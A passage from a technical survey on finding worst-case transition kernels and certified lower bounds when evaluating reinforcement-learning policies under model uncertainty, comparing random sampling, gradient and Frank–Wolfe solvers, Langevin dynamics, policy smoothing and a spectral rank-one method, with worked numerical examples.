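The tester can do much better by sampling from a smaller family. Kumar and colleagues also sample perturbations of the form −bkᵀ. Here b sets a non-negative error size for each state-action pair, and k, whose entries sum to zero, is the single direction along which every row shifts. This family contains a worst kernel for this set. It also contains the best first-order perturbation, because G is the product of a visit term and a value term.

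To first order, the share of the largest drop is now a product of two cosines. The first measures how well k lines up with the differences in v. The search for k covers only 127 dimensions, so the best of a million draws reaches about 0.41. The second measures how well b lines up with the visitation weights d(s)π(a | s). If these weights are equal for all 1,024 pairs and the tester sets the entries of b to absolute values of normal random numbers, the entries do not cancel, and nearly every draw has a cosine of about √(2/π), or 0.8. The product is 0.32, so a million rank-one draws reach about a third of the largest drop, roughly 25 times as much as a million random kernels.

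Assuming equal weights is generous, since it requires a policy that picks all eight actions equally often. A deterministic policy never takes seven of the eight actions in a state, so any error the tester assigns to those rows is wasted. Even if that policy visits all states equally, the second cosine falls by a factor of √8 and the share drops to about 11 per cent. Setting b to zero for unused actions would restore the share to a third. The same problem arises when a policy spends most of its time in a few states, and sampling b in proportion to the visits again fixes it.

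### When to use sampling

Sampling works well when there are few unknowns. A kernel with thousands of entries may depend on only a handful of uncertain quantities, such as friction coefficients, and the relevant n is then the number of those quantities. In 10 dimensions, a thousand draws get most of the way to the worst-case return, and random search cannot get stuck in a local minimum, unlike gradient descent in the example with one unknown ξ. *STORX* recommends random search for problems with very few parameters, or for finding a starting point for another method.

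Random sampling is also useful when the tester has no gradients, for example when the simulator is a closed program that returns only a score. The draws are independent, so many computers can share the work. When there are many unknowns and no gradients, sampling may still be the easiest method to run, but a small measured penalty is very weak evidence that the policy is robust.

A tester interested in typical perturbations wants the quantile. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016), which describes software for analysing control systems, separates searching for a bad case from estimating how often performance meets a given level. Estimating the frequency takes more draws. The usual Chernoff bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), gives 18,445 draws to estimate a probability to within 0.01 (ε) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). For the range of returns, Chen and Zhou's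 formula gives 1,483 draws, which is enough for 99.5 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of perturbations give a return between the lowest and highest found.

All these percentages are relative to the distribution the tester samples from. Sampling mostly small perturbations will make a policy look safer than sampling near the edge of the set, although the worst-case return is the same for both. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (Bai, Tempo and Fu) defends the uniform distribution as a reasonable default when the uncertain parameters lie in a box. The tester still has to decide which parameters to treat as uniform, because a uniform distribution over a robot's mass, for example, is not uniform over the resulting transition probabilities.

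## Local gradient-based solvers

Sampling random kernels works poorly in high dimensions because nearly all of them change the return very little. A local solver instead calculates which small change to the kernel lowers the return fastest, makes that change, and repeats from the new kernel.

### The gradient of the return

Let P be the current kernel and Q any other. The policy's values under P satisfy v_P = R^π + γP^πv_P, and its values under Q satisfy the same equation with Q in place of P. Subtracting one equation from the other, solving for the difference and averaging over starting states gives

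J_Q − J_P = γ Σ d_Q(s) π(a | s) [Q(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] v_P(s′),

where the sum runs over s, a and s′. This is exact, however far apart the kernels are. It combines the visits under Q with the values under P. Li and colleagues adapted it from an older result about changing the policy.

As Q approaches P, the visits d_Q approach d_P, which leaves the gradient:

∂J/∂P(s′ | s, a) = γ d_P(s) π(a | s) v_P(s′).

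Li and colleagues call this the adversary's policy gradient, because the adversary chooses a kernel much as an agent chooses a policy. Their adversary maximises a cost by gradient ascent, whereas one that minimises a return uses gradient descent.

The factor d_P(s)π(a | s) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, so errors in rows the policy rarely uses have little effect on the return. The factor γv_P(s′) is the discounted value of the next state. As before, only differences in this value between next states affect the return.

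In the machine example, the values are 8.594 for the working state and 7.031 for the broken one, a difference of 1.563. Starting from the working state, the machine makes 8.594 discounted visits to that state and 1.406 to the broken one. Lowering the probability that a working machine stays working therefore reduces the return at a rate of 0.9 × 8.594 × 1.563 = 12.08. The rate is 1.98 for the probability that a broken machine returns to the working state. At these rates, lowering the first probability by 0.1 would reduce the return by 1.208. The actual reduction is 1.060, because the machine spends less time in the working state as the probability falls.

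The formula also takes much less computation than estimating the gradient by changing one entry of P at a time. Solving one linear system for v_P and another for d_P is enough to compute every entry of the gradient. Changing entries one at a time would take 131,072 extra evaluations for a model with 128 states and 8 actions.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest local solver takes a small step against the gradient. The result usually lies outside the uncertainty set, so the solver then projects it onto the set by moving to the nearest permitted kernel. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) applies this method to a fixed policy. For a convex rectangular set, the projection splits into a separate quadratic problem for each row or each state. The algorithm runs for a chosen number of steps and keeps the best kernel it finds.

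Its proof uses a constant step size of (1 − γ)³/(2γS²), where S is the number of states. For the machine this is 0.00014, and the first step lowers the working machine's probability by only 0.0008. The step is small because it must be safe for every problem of that size. Li and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 on a random problem with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.6 would take more than 10¹⁸ steps. They stopped the method once the return changed by no more than 0.00002 between steps, a rule they acknowledge has no theoretical justification. With steps this short, a small change may only mean that the solver is moving slowly.

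For large models, *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs* also proposes a kernel with fewer unknowns. It multiplies each nominal probability by exp(θᵀφ(s′)/λ_sa) and rescales each row to sum to 1, where φ(s′) contains features of the next state, θ is a set of weights shared by all rows, and λ_sa scales their effect on one row. Transitions that are impossible in the nominal model stay impossible. The gradient becomes an average over simulated transitions, so a tester can estimate it without storing the whole kernel. But the shared weights couple the rows, so the global guarantee for convex rectangular sets does not cover this kernel.

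### The Frank–Wolfe method

With a coupled set, the projection can no longer be computed row by row. In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for S- and Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with General Parameterization*, Satheesh, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that solving a quadratic problem over all the parameters at every step takes too much computation to be practical. They prefer the Frank–Wolfe method, which only needs to solve a linear problem at each step. How much computation this saves depends on the set, since Li and colleagues note that projections onto L₁ and L₂ balls are quick.

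Each Frank–Wolfe iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current kernel P.
2. Find the permitted kernel Q with the largest predicted drop in return, treating the return as linear.
3. Stop if the predicted drop is at most a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, move a fraction α of the way from P to Q.

If the set is convex, it contains every kernel between P and Q, so the method never needs a projection. Li and colleagues call their version conservative policy iteration. In a rectangular set, step 2 picks, for each state, the rows with the lowest average of v_P. Moving all the way to Q would then be policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision processes, with the adversary as the agent; the method is conservative because it moves only part of the way.

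Suppose the machine's two probabilities share the L₂ budget of 0.1, and the solver starts at the nominal kernel and always takes full steps. The first step lowers the probabilities by 0.099 and 0.016, which brings the return from 8.594 to 7.497. The second step changes these reductions to 0.095 and 0.032 and brings the return to 7.483, which is the worst case to three decimal places.

The convergence proof uses far shorter steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues set α to the predicted drop times (1 − γ)³/(4γ²). The first predicted drop for the machine is 1.225, so α is about 0.0004. Their bound on the number of iterations is 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵), which is 6.5 billion for ε = 0.01. A tester would normally try a longer step and shorten it only if the return failed to fall.

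### SLSQP

Many testers use a ready-made solver such as sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a general method for smooth problems with constraints. Dieter Kraft wrote the original code, and SciPy's *fmin_slsqp* makes it available in Python. The user supplies one starting point, the function to minimise and the constraints. At each iteration, SLSQP builds a quadratic model of the problem from the current gradient and an estimate of the curvature, and replaces the constraints with linear approximations. It solves this simpler problem to get a direction, then searches along that direction for a suitable step.

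The curvature estimate usually lets SLSQP finish in far fewer iterations than plain gradient descent, but it also limits how large a problem the method can handle. A full kernel with 128 states and 8 actions has 131,072 entries, and a matrix describing the curvature between every pair of them has about 17 billion. SLSQP is better suited to problems with a few dozen or a few hundred unknowns.

By default, SciPy's *minimize(method='SLSQP')* allows 100 iterations and uses a precision goal of 10⁻⁶ for the function's value. This goal applies to progress near the current point, not to the distance from the worst-case return. It is also absolute, so multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 can change when the solver stops. If the user supplies no gradient, SciPy estimates one numerically, which requires the extra computation described above.

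The documentation for Qiskit's *SLSQP*, another wrapper around Kraft's code, recommends the method for functions and constraints that are twice continuously differentiable. The return meets this condition, and so does a squared L₂ limit. An L₁ limit has corners, so the tester should rewrite it as linear inequalities with extra variables.

### Why stopping proves only stationarity

At a stationary point, no permitted direction lowers the return to first order. Local solvers look for such points, and a stationary point need not be the global minimum. For the machine, if the adversary lowers the two probabilities by x and y, the return is

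J = 10(0.55 − 0.9y)/(0.64 + 0.9x − 0.9y).

In general, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the kernel's entries. With more states, the polynomials have higher degrees, and the ratio can have many local minima.

In the earlier example with one unknown ξ, the return has two local minima, and gradient descent from the nominal value stops at the higher one, ξ = 0.2. Frank–Wolfe also moves there, because the linear prediction at the nominal value is lowest at that end. The predicted drop at 0.2 is zero, so Frank–Wolfe stops under any tolerance and reports a worst-case return of 0.576 instead of 0.456.

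### Why rectangular sets are an exception

In a rectangular set, a stationary point is a global minimum if the policy can reach every state. This follows from the exact formula for J_Q − J_P. Suppose P is stationary and the policy visits state s. The adversary can change the rows for s alone, so no permitted rows for s have a lower policy-weighted average of v_P than the current ones. Each visited state therefore contributes zero or more to J_Q − J_P for every permitted Q, so J_Q is at least J_P.

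The argument can fail when some states are unvisited. Suppose the adversary can send the process to state C with any probability from 0 to 0.5, and otherwise to state D, where the return is 0.5. The adversary can also set the return at C anywhere from 0 to 1. A solver that starts with probability 0 of reaching C and a return of 1 there gets stuck at an overall return of 0.5. Raising the probability alone would increase the overall return, and lowering the return at C alone has no effect while C is never reached. Changing the probability to 0.5 and the return at C to 0 would lower the overall return to 0.25.

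Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming irreducibility, which means that the policy can eventually get from any state to any other under every kernel in the s-rectangular hull of U. For a rectangular set, one kernel is worst for all starting distributions, so a tester can also run the solver with a starting distribution that gives every state some weight, then evaluate the resulting kernel from the real start. This doesn't work for coupled sets, where the worst kernel can depend on the start.

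The robust Bellman recursion already solves the rectangular case, usually more easily. The result is still useful because it extends to nearly rectangular sets, with an error term.

### The error bound for coupled sets

Li and colleagues prove that if the set is convex and the irreducibility assumption holds, Frank–Wolfe with their step sizes stops within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The return it reports exceeds the worst-case return by at most

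δ_d(2ε + δ_P).

The tolerance appears twice because the method may solve the linear problem in step 2 only to within ε, and it stops when the predicted drop for that approximate solution is at most ε. The true largest predicted drop is then at most 2ε.

δ_P measures how far the set is from rectangular. At a given kernel, it compares the largest drop that the linear prediction allows over the s-rectangular hull with the largest over the set itself. The absolute version of δ_P is the maximum of this difference over all kernels in the set. It is zero for a rectangular set, so the error can be made as small as desired by reducing ε.

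δ_d measures how much the adversary can shift the policy's visits. It is the largest ratio, over all states and all pairs of kernels in the hull, between the visits to a state under one kernel and under the other. A large δ_d means that a row with almost no effect at the solver's final kernel could matter a great deal under another one. Without irreducibility the ratio can be infinite. The machine's set, for example, contains a kernel under which a working machine never breaks, so the broken state gets no visits at all.

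The proof compares only the solver's final kernel with the hull's worst kernel, so the tester can use the values of δ_P and δ_d for those two kernels. For the machine, δ_P is 0.272 and δ_d is 1.12, which gives a bound of about 0.304, although the solver has found the worst case. In the ξ example, where the solver stops at 0.2, δ_P is 0.1 and δ_d is 3.5, which gives a bound of 0.35. The actual error is 0.12.

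Neither bound is tighter than the one the robust Bellman recursion gives. For the machine, subtracting 0.304 from 7.483 gives a certified lower bound of 7.180, while the worst-case return over the hull is 7.188. For ξ, the certified bound is 0.226 and the hull's worst-case return is 0.366. The certified bound can never exceed the hull's worst-case return, because the proof first replaces the set by its hull and then bounds the distance to that return. A tester who wants a number is better off computing the hull's return directly. The theorem is more useful for explaining why local search does well when coupling is weak.

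When coupling is strong, the bound can be useless. For an L₂ ball in which 100 states contribute equally to the gradient, the largest drop under the linear prediction is ten times as large for the hull as for the ball, so δ_P is nine times the ball's drop. The general bound on δ_d is worse still. Li and colleagues show that, with a uniform starting distribution, δ_d is at most S/(1 − γ), which is 250 for 100 states and γ = 0.6. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns in that problem lie between 0 and 2.5, so with δ_d at 250, any δ_P above 0.01 makes the bound wider than the range of possible returns.

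Satheesh and colleagues prove a similar result for kernels that depend linearly on a set of parameters. Their error also includes a term for non-rectangularity that extra iterations cannot remove. Their full algorithm recomputes the best policy for each kernel it tries, so it does not output the worst-case return of one fixed policy. However, the inequality behind the result holds for a fixed policy.

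### Long-run average rewards

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the undiscounted average reward per step. The nominal machine works 83.3 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.833. If the adversary lowers both probabilities by 0.1, the average falls to 0.667. The gradient has the same two-factor form as before, but the long-run share of time in a state replaces discounted visits, and the relative advantage of starting in a state replaces its discounted value.

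Wang, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Policy Gradient for Robust Average-Reward MDPs Beyond Rectangularity*, were the first to study the search for the worst kernel in this setting. They give one gradient method for rectangular sets and another for general sets, and prove that both converge. For a coupled set, however, the method may converge to a kernel that is not the worst case. A training algorithm called robust projected policy gradient uses the two methods for its inner search, accepting a rough answer in early updates and tightening the tolerance as the policy improves. Satheesh and colleagues list the training algorithm's iteration count as proportional to 1/ε⁴.

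Wang and Si (2026) note in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that the method applies to ergodic problems with finite tables of states and actions. In an ergodic problem, the process keeps returning to every state and does not settle into a fixed cycle. Without some condition of this kind, a small change in the transition probabilities can make the long-run average reward jump. For example, a machine that is never repaired might have a long-run average of 1 if it never breaks, but 0 if it has even a tiny chance of breaking at each step, so there is no gradient to follow between the two cases.

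### Restarts

The usual remedy for local minima is to run the solver from several starting points and keep the lowest return. In the ξ example, every start above 0.375 leads to the worst case. These starts make up 65 per cent of the interval, so at least one of three random starts finds the worst case with probability 1 − 0.35³, or about 96 per cent.

Restarts cannot prove that the lowest return found is the worst case. If 20 random starts all end at the same return, the argument used for random sampling gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 14 per cent of starts lead to a lower one. With 299 starts, the bound falls to 1 per cent. The share of starts that lead to the global minimum may be far smaller still, as in the earlier example where only those in a thin cap of a ball did.

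In the integer-programming construction, a large reward M penalises fractional values of ξ, so every permitted combination of zeros and ones is a local minimum. With 30 unknowns and no further constraints, there are about a billion such minima, and descent from a random start tends to end at the nearest one.

Carefully chosen starting points can do better than random ones. The worst kernel in the rectangular hull takes little compute to find, and the permitted kernel nearest to it is a natural starting point. In the ξ example, the hull's worst kernel uses the values 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 for the three transitions. The nearest shared value is their average, 0.533, and descent from there reaches the true worst case. Another reasonable starting point is the kernel with the lowest return in a batch of random draws.

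For a small enough L₂ ball, restarts are unnecessary. If the gradient is never zero, every stationary point lies on the ball's surface, in the direction from the center opposite to the gradient at that point. There is only one such point if the gradient's direction changes slowly enough across the ball. This is guaranteed when the radius times the largest curvature is less than the smallest gradient length, provided no probability in the ball is negative. For the machine with a shared budget, the radius times the largest curvature is about 7 and the smallest gradient length is about 9.5, so the local solver's answer is the worst case. In a larger model, it may be difficult to prove bounds on the curvature and gradient length over the whole ball.

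A result from a single start is therefore weak evidence about local search in general, because a different starting point, step rule or tolerance could change it. Li and colleagues found that Frank–Wolfe gave milder worst cases than gradient search with added noise, but they started Frank–Wolfe only once, from the nominal kernel. Their result is evidence against relying on one descent, but ten descents from different kernels might have closed the gap. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing time and use the local solver's share for restarts.

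## Global search and certified bounds

People use "global" for different properties of a method. Sometimes it means that the search does not depend on a single starting point, as when a tester restarts a local solver from many kernels. Such a search can still miss the worst case every time. Sometimes it means that the search provably reaches the worst case eventually. Uniform random sampling has this property whenever the return is continuous, yet testing a million random kernels may reveal only about 1 per cent of the largest drop in return. Either kind of search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

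In the third sense, a method computes a certified lower bound, meaning that no permitted perturbation can push the return below it. For a coupled set, the Bellman recursion over the rectangular hull gives such a bound, but it may not produce a permitted kernel whose return is close to the bound. Splitting the range of ξ into ever smaller boxes closes the gap between the lower bound and the lowest return found, by raising the first and lowering the second. But with 20 unknowns, each divided into ten intervals, there are 10²⁰ boxes to bound.

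### Projected Langevin dynamics

Li and colleagues search coupled sets with projected Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. They describe the kernel by q uncertain parameters, collected in a vector ξ. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the return at the current ξ, and move against it by η times the gradient.
2. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation √(2η/β) to every parameter.
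3. Replace the result with the nearest permitted point.

In the example with one unknown, take η = 0.01 and β = 160. At the nominal value, 0.3, the slope is 0.24, so the gradient step lowers ξ by 0.0024. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.011, so ξ still rises in about four steps out of ten. If ξ leaves the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, the projection moves it to the nearer end.

With small steps and a long enough run, the distribution of ξ approaches the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−βJ(ξ)). A larger β, or equivalently a lower temperature 1/β, concentrates the distribution more on low returns. At β = 10, the density at the true worst case, ξ = 0.7, is 3.3 times the density at the false one, ξ = 0.2. At β = 160, it is about 200 million times as high. The probability of drawing a return below the local solver's 0.576 is 0.3 under uniform sampling, 0.52 under the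 Gibbs distribution at β = 10, and almost 1 at β = 160.

A low temperature also makes it harder to escape from a local minimum, and at a very low temperature the search is ordinary gradient descent. To get from ξ = 0.2 to the worst case, the search must cross the peak at 0.375, where the return is 0.049 higher. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to exp(0.049β), which is 1.6 at β = 10 and about 2,500 at β = 160. At a high temperature the search moves freely but does not settle in any minimum.

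### The guarantee and its cost

Li and colleagues prove that the expected return of the final kernel is at most J_U + ε if β is large enough and the number of iterations is at least

c₂ exp(c₃qᵇ) / εᵃ,

where a is more than 4 and b more than 1. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the count by more than 10,000, and the count grows exponentially, or slightly faster, with the number of parameters. The result also holds if the tester estimates the gradients from simulations, provided the errors have no heavy tails.

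By a rough calculation, noise near a minimum in q dimensions keeps the return between q/(2β) and q/β above its lowest value. Getting within ε therefore requires β to be around q/ε. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with β, so it also grows exponentially with q.

The theorem is stated for every β above a threshold, but the formula does not contain β. If β is very large, the noise disappears and the search in the example above stops at ξ = 0.2, however small ε is. The constants in the formula must therefore depend on β. Since β has to rise as ε falls, the computation needed for greater accuracy may grow faster than the formula suggests.

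Evaluating a policy over a general coupled set is strongly NP-hard, so some heavy computation is unavoidable in the worst case. Langevin dynamics is a simple algorithm that is slow in the worst case but may be fast on easier problems.

### Why one run proves little

A guarantee about the expected return allows some runs to fail badly. Suppose that one run in twelve ends at ξ = 0.2 and the others find the worst case exactly. The average error is 0.12/12 = 0.01, so the method meets its guarantee for ε = 0.01, but a tester who gets the failed run reports 0.576 instead of 0.456.

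Li and colleagues use Markov's inequality to bound the error of a single run. The error is never negative, so it is below ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 20ε. Repeating the search increases confidence with less computation. Each run has an error of at most 2ε with probability at least one half, so the best of five independent runs meets this bound with probability at least 31/32.

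If the tester knew the runs were long enough, subtracting 2ε from the lowest return would give a lower bound with that confidence. The theorem does not supply values for its constants, so nobody can use it to check whether the runs were long enough.

### Experiments on coupled sets

Li and colleagues compared Langevin dynamics with the Frank–Wolfe method on a five-by-five grid. In reward terms, the agent gets 0 in the goal corner, −10 in the opposite corner and −0.2 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The policy picks each of the four directions with equal probability. Under the nominal kernel, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each other neighbouring cell with probability 0.1.

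They ran Langevin dynamics 20 times for 100 iterations each, with β = 160 and η = 0.8, and kept the best kernel from each run. Both methods started from the nominal kernel. On a rectangular set they agreed, as the theory predicts. The coupled set was an ellipsoid of size r in 2,400 parameters:

Σᵢ i(ξᵢ − nominal ξᵢ)² ≤ r.

For r below about 1, Langevin dynamics found lower returns than Frank–Wolfe, and for larger r the two matched. The standard deviation between Langevin runs was only 0.04 to 0.08. On two-by-two grids, Langevin dynamics found worst-case costs up to 80 per cent higher.

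The paper suggests that Frank–Wolfe got trapped in local optima on the small sets, and that the large sets were almost rectangular. Neither explanation fits the set very well. The return is closest to linear on a small set, so misleading local minima are least likely there. Even at r = 10, the last parameter can move by at most 0.065, and every row could vary freely only if r were above 100,000.

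Step length may explain part of the gap. With these settings, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each parameter, so the noise vector has a typical length of 4.9. At r = 0.01, no parameter can move by more than 0.1. Almost every step therefore lands far outside the set, and the projection has a large effect on the next point. Frank–Wolfe used the very short steps from its convergence proof. The comparison does not include a run of the Langevin algorithm without noise, which would have shown how much the noise itself contributed.

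The theorem cannot explain the good results either. With 2,400 parameters and β = 160, the estimate above puts a typical Gibbs draw 7.5 to 15 above the minimum, unless the objective varies by less than that over the whole set. Keeping the best kernel helps, but the good results on this problem are an empirical finding.

Langevin dynamics took 310 to 429 seconds on average, depending on r, and Frank–Wolfe took 499 to 1,950. Langevin dynamics stopped after 100 iterations regardless of progress, whereas Frank–Wolfe ran until its predicted drop fell below 0.01. The times show that a short noisy search can be useful, but they don't measure how long each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

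### Two further tests

The second experiment compared two local solvers, Frank–Wolfe and projected gradient descent, on random problems with ten actions and a rectangular set. With 100 states, Frank–Wolfe took 28 seconds on average and gradient descent 51. With 400 states, the times were 1,120 and 5,328 seconds. The returns differed by at most 2.5 per cent, and Frank–Wolfe's were the more accurate. (The paper gives a Frank–Wolfe tolerance that works out at 2.5 for 100 states, as large as the whole range of possible returns, so this must be a misprint.)

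The third experiment used Langevin dynamics inside a training algorithm. The task was to decide when to repair a machine with ten possible conditions, with the kernel estimated from a record of n past steps. At each of 100 policy updates, the algorithm ran 50 Langevin iterations to search for a kernel under which the policy performs badly. Li and colleagues compared the resulting policies with those from an older method by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, which approximates the worst case. They scored both sets of policies under the true kernel, where the best possible return is −5.98.

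With five unknown probabilities, the two methods' returns never differed by more than 0.04. With 25 unknowns, they differed widely when data were scarce. The table shows the range of returns across four confidence levels for the uncertainty set.

| Recorded steps n | Training with Langevin search | Older approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −8.40 to −6.48 | −19.29 to −13.44 |
| 1,000 | −6.96 to −6.27 | −10.60 to −8.45 |
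| 2,500 | −6.36 to −6.08 | −8.47 to −6.55 |
| 5,000 | −6.49 to −6.23 | −6.64 to −6.50 |

These are returns under one true kernel, so they are only indirect evidence for the search. A search that misses the worst kernel can still produce a good policy if the kernels it finds are bad in similar ways.

### Reuse in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the designer has a fixed record of past states and actions and cannot experiment further. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) estimates a policy's long-run average reward from a single such record. Its uncertainty set contains the kernels whose relative entropy from the estimated kernel, averaged over the visits in the data, is at most ρ. Relative entropy measures how different two probability distributions are. All states share the limit ρ, so the set is coupled, and the paper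 again uses Langevin dynamics to search it.

Here the global minimum matters for a statistical reason. The authors prove that the chance of the worst-case estimate exceeding the true average reward falls roughly as exp(−ρT), where T is the length of the record, and that no estimator with the same protection is less pessimistic. Both results concern the exact minimum. If the search stops at a milder kernel, the estimate is too high and the protection no longer follows. (The paper also gives a single-run guarantee, but prints its inequality the wrong way round for a minimum. It says that the return is unlikely to be far below the worst case, which is true of any permitted kernel.)

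Li and colleagues tested their new estimator on a grid world, using 20 records at each of three lengths from 500 to 2,000 steps. It predicted higher rewards than two existing estimators at the same measured rate of disappointment. They also trained policies for the machine-repair task and counted which of three methods did best in 100 trials. Their method won most often with records of up to about 400 steps, and a non-robust method won most often with longer ones. On the shortest records, their method lost its lead over one with a rectangular uncertainty set. They believe Langevin dynamics was at fault, because short records give large uncertainty sets and the search then returns suboptimal estimates. That suspicion is worth taking seriously because the same group introduced this use of Langevin dynamics.

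### Certificates from added noise

A certificate for a neural policy that reads images has to cover far too many possible observations to check one by one. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* covers them by changing the policy so that the agent adds fresh normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each observation before acting on it. The adversary may also disturb the observations, but the squares of all its disturbances over an episode must sum to at most B².

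Suppose that the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under any permitted attack, it then succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. For p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.87 at B = 0.5σ, 0.74 at B = σ and 0.36 at B = 2σ.

If B is small compared with σ, the noise gives the disturbed inputs nearly the same distribution as the undisturbed ones, so no event can become much more or less likely. In reinforcement learning, the adversary can also react to what has already happened in the episode, but the paper proves that this does not weaken the bound. In the worst possible game, an adversary that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation does as much damage as one that reacts during the episode.

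For other rewards, the method applies the same formula to the probability of exceeding each possible total and adds up the results. A tester has to estimate these probabilities, so the bound holds with a stated confidence, which is 95 per cent in the paper's experiments. Even if the agent succeeds in all of 10,000 episodes, the tester can only use a p of about 0.9997, and the guarantee falls below one half once B exceeds 3.4σ. Adding more noise raises this threshold but makes the agent play worse.

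The certificate covers only the noisy agent, not the original policy.

### The gap between attack and certificate

The paper also reports an attack on the noisy agents, so the worst-case return of the same policy lies between the certified return and the return under attack. The agents did much better under attack than the certificate guaranteed. The paper leaves open whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak, since an agent that adds its own noise is difficult to attack.

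The bound is likely to be somewhat loose for Pong. If only p is known about the agent, no better bound is possible, because some game attains this one. In that game, a threshold on one number in the first observation decides the outcome. Pong does not work like that, but a bound based on p alone must also hold for games that do. The paper's Pong results cover a single point, or about 100 time steps, and the paper reports that the certificates do not scale to a full game.

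Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, tighten the lower bound on the worst-case return. They consider every distribution of episodes within a fixed statistical distance of the undisturbed one, and find the lowest expected reward by solving a convex problem with two variables. They choose the variables using 1,000 episodes, then compute the bound from 10,000 new ones at 99 per cent confidence. Any permitted values of the variables give a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes it looser.

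On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and on the video game Freeway, Mu and colleagues' bound was higher than the policy-smoothing bound at larger budgets, especially on Freeway. The advantage shrank as σ grew. They plotted the results of attacks on the noisy agents alongside both bounds. They also found the reward bound from *CROP* much weaker, and suggest this may be because it focuses on disturbances at each separate step.

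The improvement over policy smoothing must come from handling limited data better. If the distribution of total rewards were known exactly, the older formula would already be the best possible, because a single game can be the worst case for every reward threshold at once. With 10,000 episodes, however, its allowance for sampling error weakens the bound considerably. If every episode passes some threshold, the older method's lower bound on the probability of passing, at 99 per cent confidence, is only 0.984, which falls to 0.55 at B = 2σ. An exact calculation for that one threshold would give 0.91 instead of 0.55.

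Mu and colleagues extend the approach to an adversary that changes a limited number of actions. The certified agent must then sometimes deliberately choose a bad action, so this certificate, too, is for a modified policy.

### Bounds for the original policy

Bound propagation leaves the policy unchanged. The tester passes a whole range of observations through the network at once, layer by layer, and computes limits on each result. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The limits at the last layer show which actions the policy might take after a permitted disturbance.

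Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, combine these limits with a Bellman equation. Let Â(s) be the set of actions that the limits cannot rule out in state s. The bound on the return after action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′) over a′ in Â(s′).

The recursion works because the adversary has a separate limit at every time step, much as with a rectangular set of kernels. If Â(s) contained exactly the actions the adversary can cause, the solution would be the worst-case return of a deterministic policy. Bound propagation may include extra actions, which can only lower the solution, so it is a certified lower bound for the original policy.

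The extra actions can push the bound far below the true worst-case return. Suppose three actions in some state lead to returns of 10, 9 and 2, and the adversary can cause only the first two. The worst-case value of the state is 9, but if the limits are too loose to rule out the third action, the bound is 2. Limits usually loosen from layer to layer because the calculation treats related quantities as if they could vary separately, as the bound that gave each transition its own ξ did.

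In practice, Liang and colleagues train a second neural network, called a critic, to satisfy the equation approximately on recorded transitions. When the actions are continuous, they search for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may stop above it. The critic is useful for training, where it steers the policy away from dangerous states without a separate attacker. The exact solution of the equation would be a certificate, but the critic's output is an estimate that can be above or below the worst-case return.

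A tester could fix this by checking the critic. If its value for every state and action exceeds the right-hand side of the equation by at most e, subtracting e/(1 − γ) from the critic gives a valid lower bound. At γ = 0.99 the correction is 100e, so the critic must be very accurate. The check must also cover every state, including those missing from the recorded data, and requires the transition probabilities or proven limits on them.

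## The spectral method for coupled transition errors

Random sampling, local solvers and Langevin dynamics all look for a bad kernel by trying kernels. Kumar and colleagues replace most of that search with linear algebra for one kind of coupled set, an L₂ ball of radius β around the nominal kernel P̂. This β is unrelated to the one that controlled the noise in Langevin dynamics. The method is called spectral because its central step uses the eigenvectors of a matrix.

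The derivation assumes β is small enough that every array in the ball is a valid kernel, with no negative probabilities.

### From one ball to many rectangular sets

For any kernel in the ball, let b_sa be the distance between its row for state s and action a and the nominal row. The squares of these distances add up to at most β². Conversely, if the adversary picks a list b of non-negative limits whose squares add up to at most β² and moves each row by no more than its own limit, the resulting kernel is in the ball. The ball is therefore a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the rows.

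Once the adversary has fixed a division b, the rest of the problem is rectangular and the robust Bellman equation applies. Let u(s) be the worst-case return from state s under that division. In each row, the adversary wants the shift that lowers the average of u the most. The entries of a shift must sum to zero, so the best shift of length b_sa points directly against u − ū, where ū is the mean of u. If k is u − ū rescaled to length 1, the new row is

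P̂(· | s, a) − b_sa k.

Every row shifts in the same direction k, and only the size of the shift varies. The worst kernel for this division is therefore P̂ − bkᵀ, a rank-one perturbation of the nominal kernel. The worst kernel in the whole ball has this form too, because it is also the worst in one of the rectangular sets. With 128 states and 8 actions, the adversary chooses 1,152 numbers instead of 131,072.

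Kumar, Derman and colleagues had already found the rank-one form for rectangular sets in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), and left open which other convex sets share it. Their formula for k uses the worst-case values u, which a tester doesn't know in advance. The 2025 paper extends the result to a coupled set and expresses the penalty in terms of the nominal model alone.

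### The penalty as a ratio

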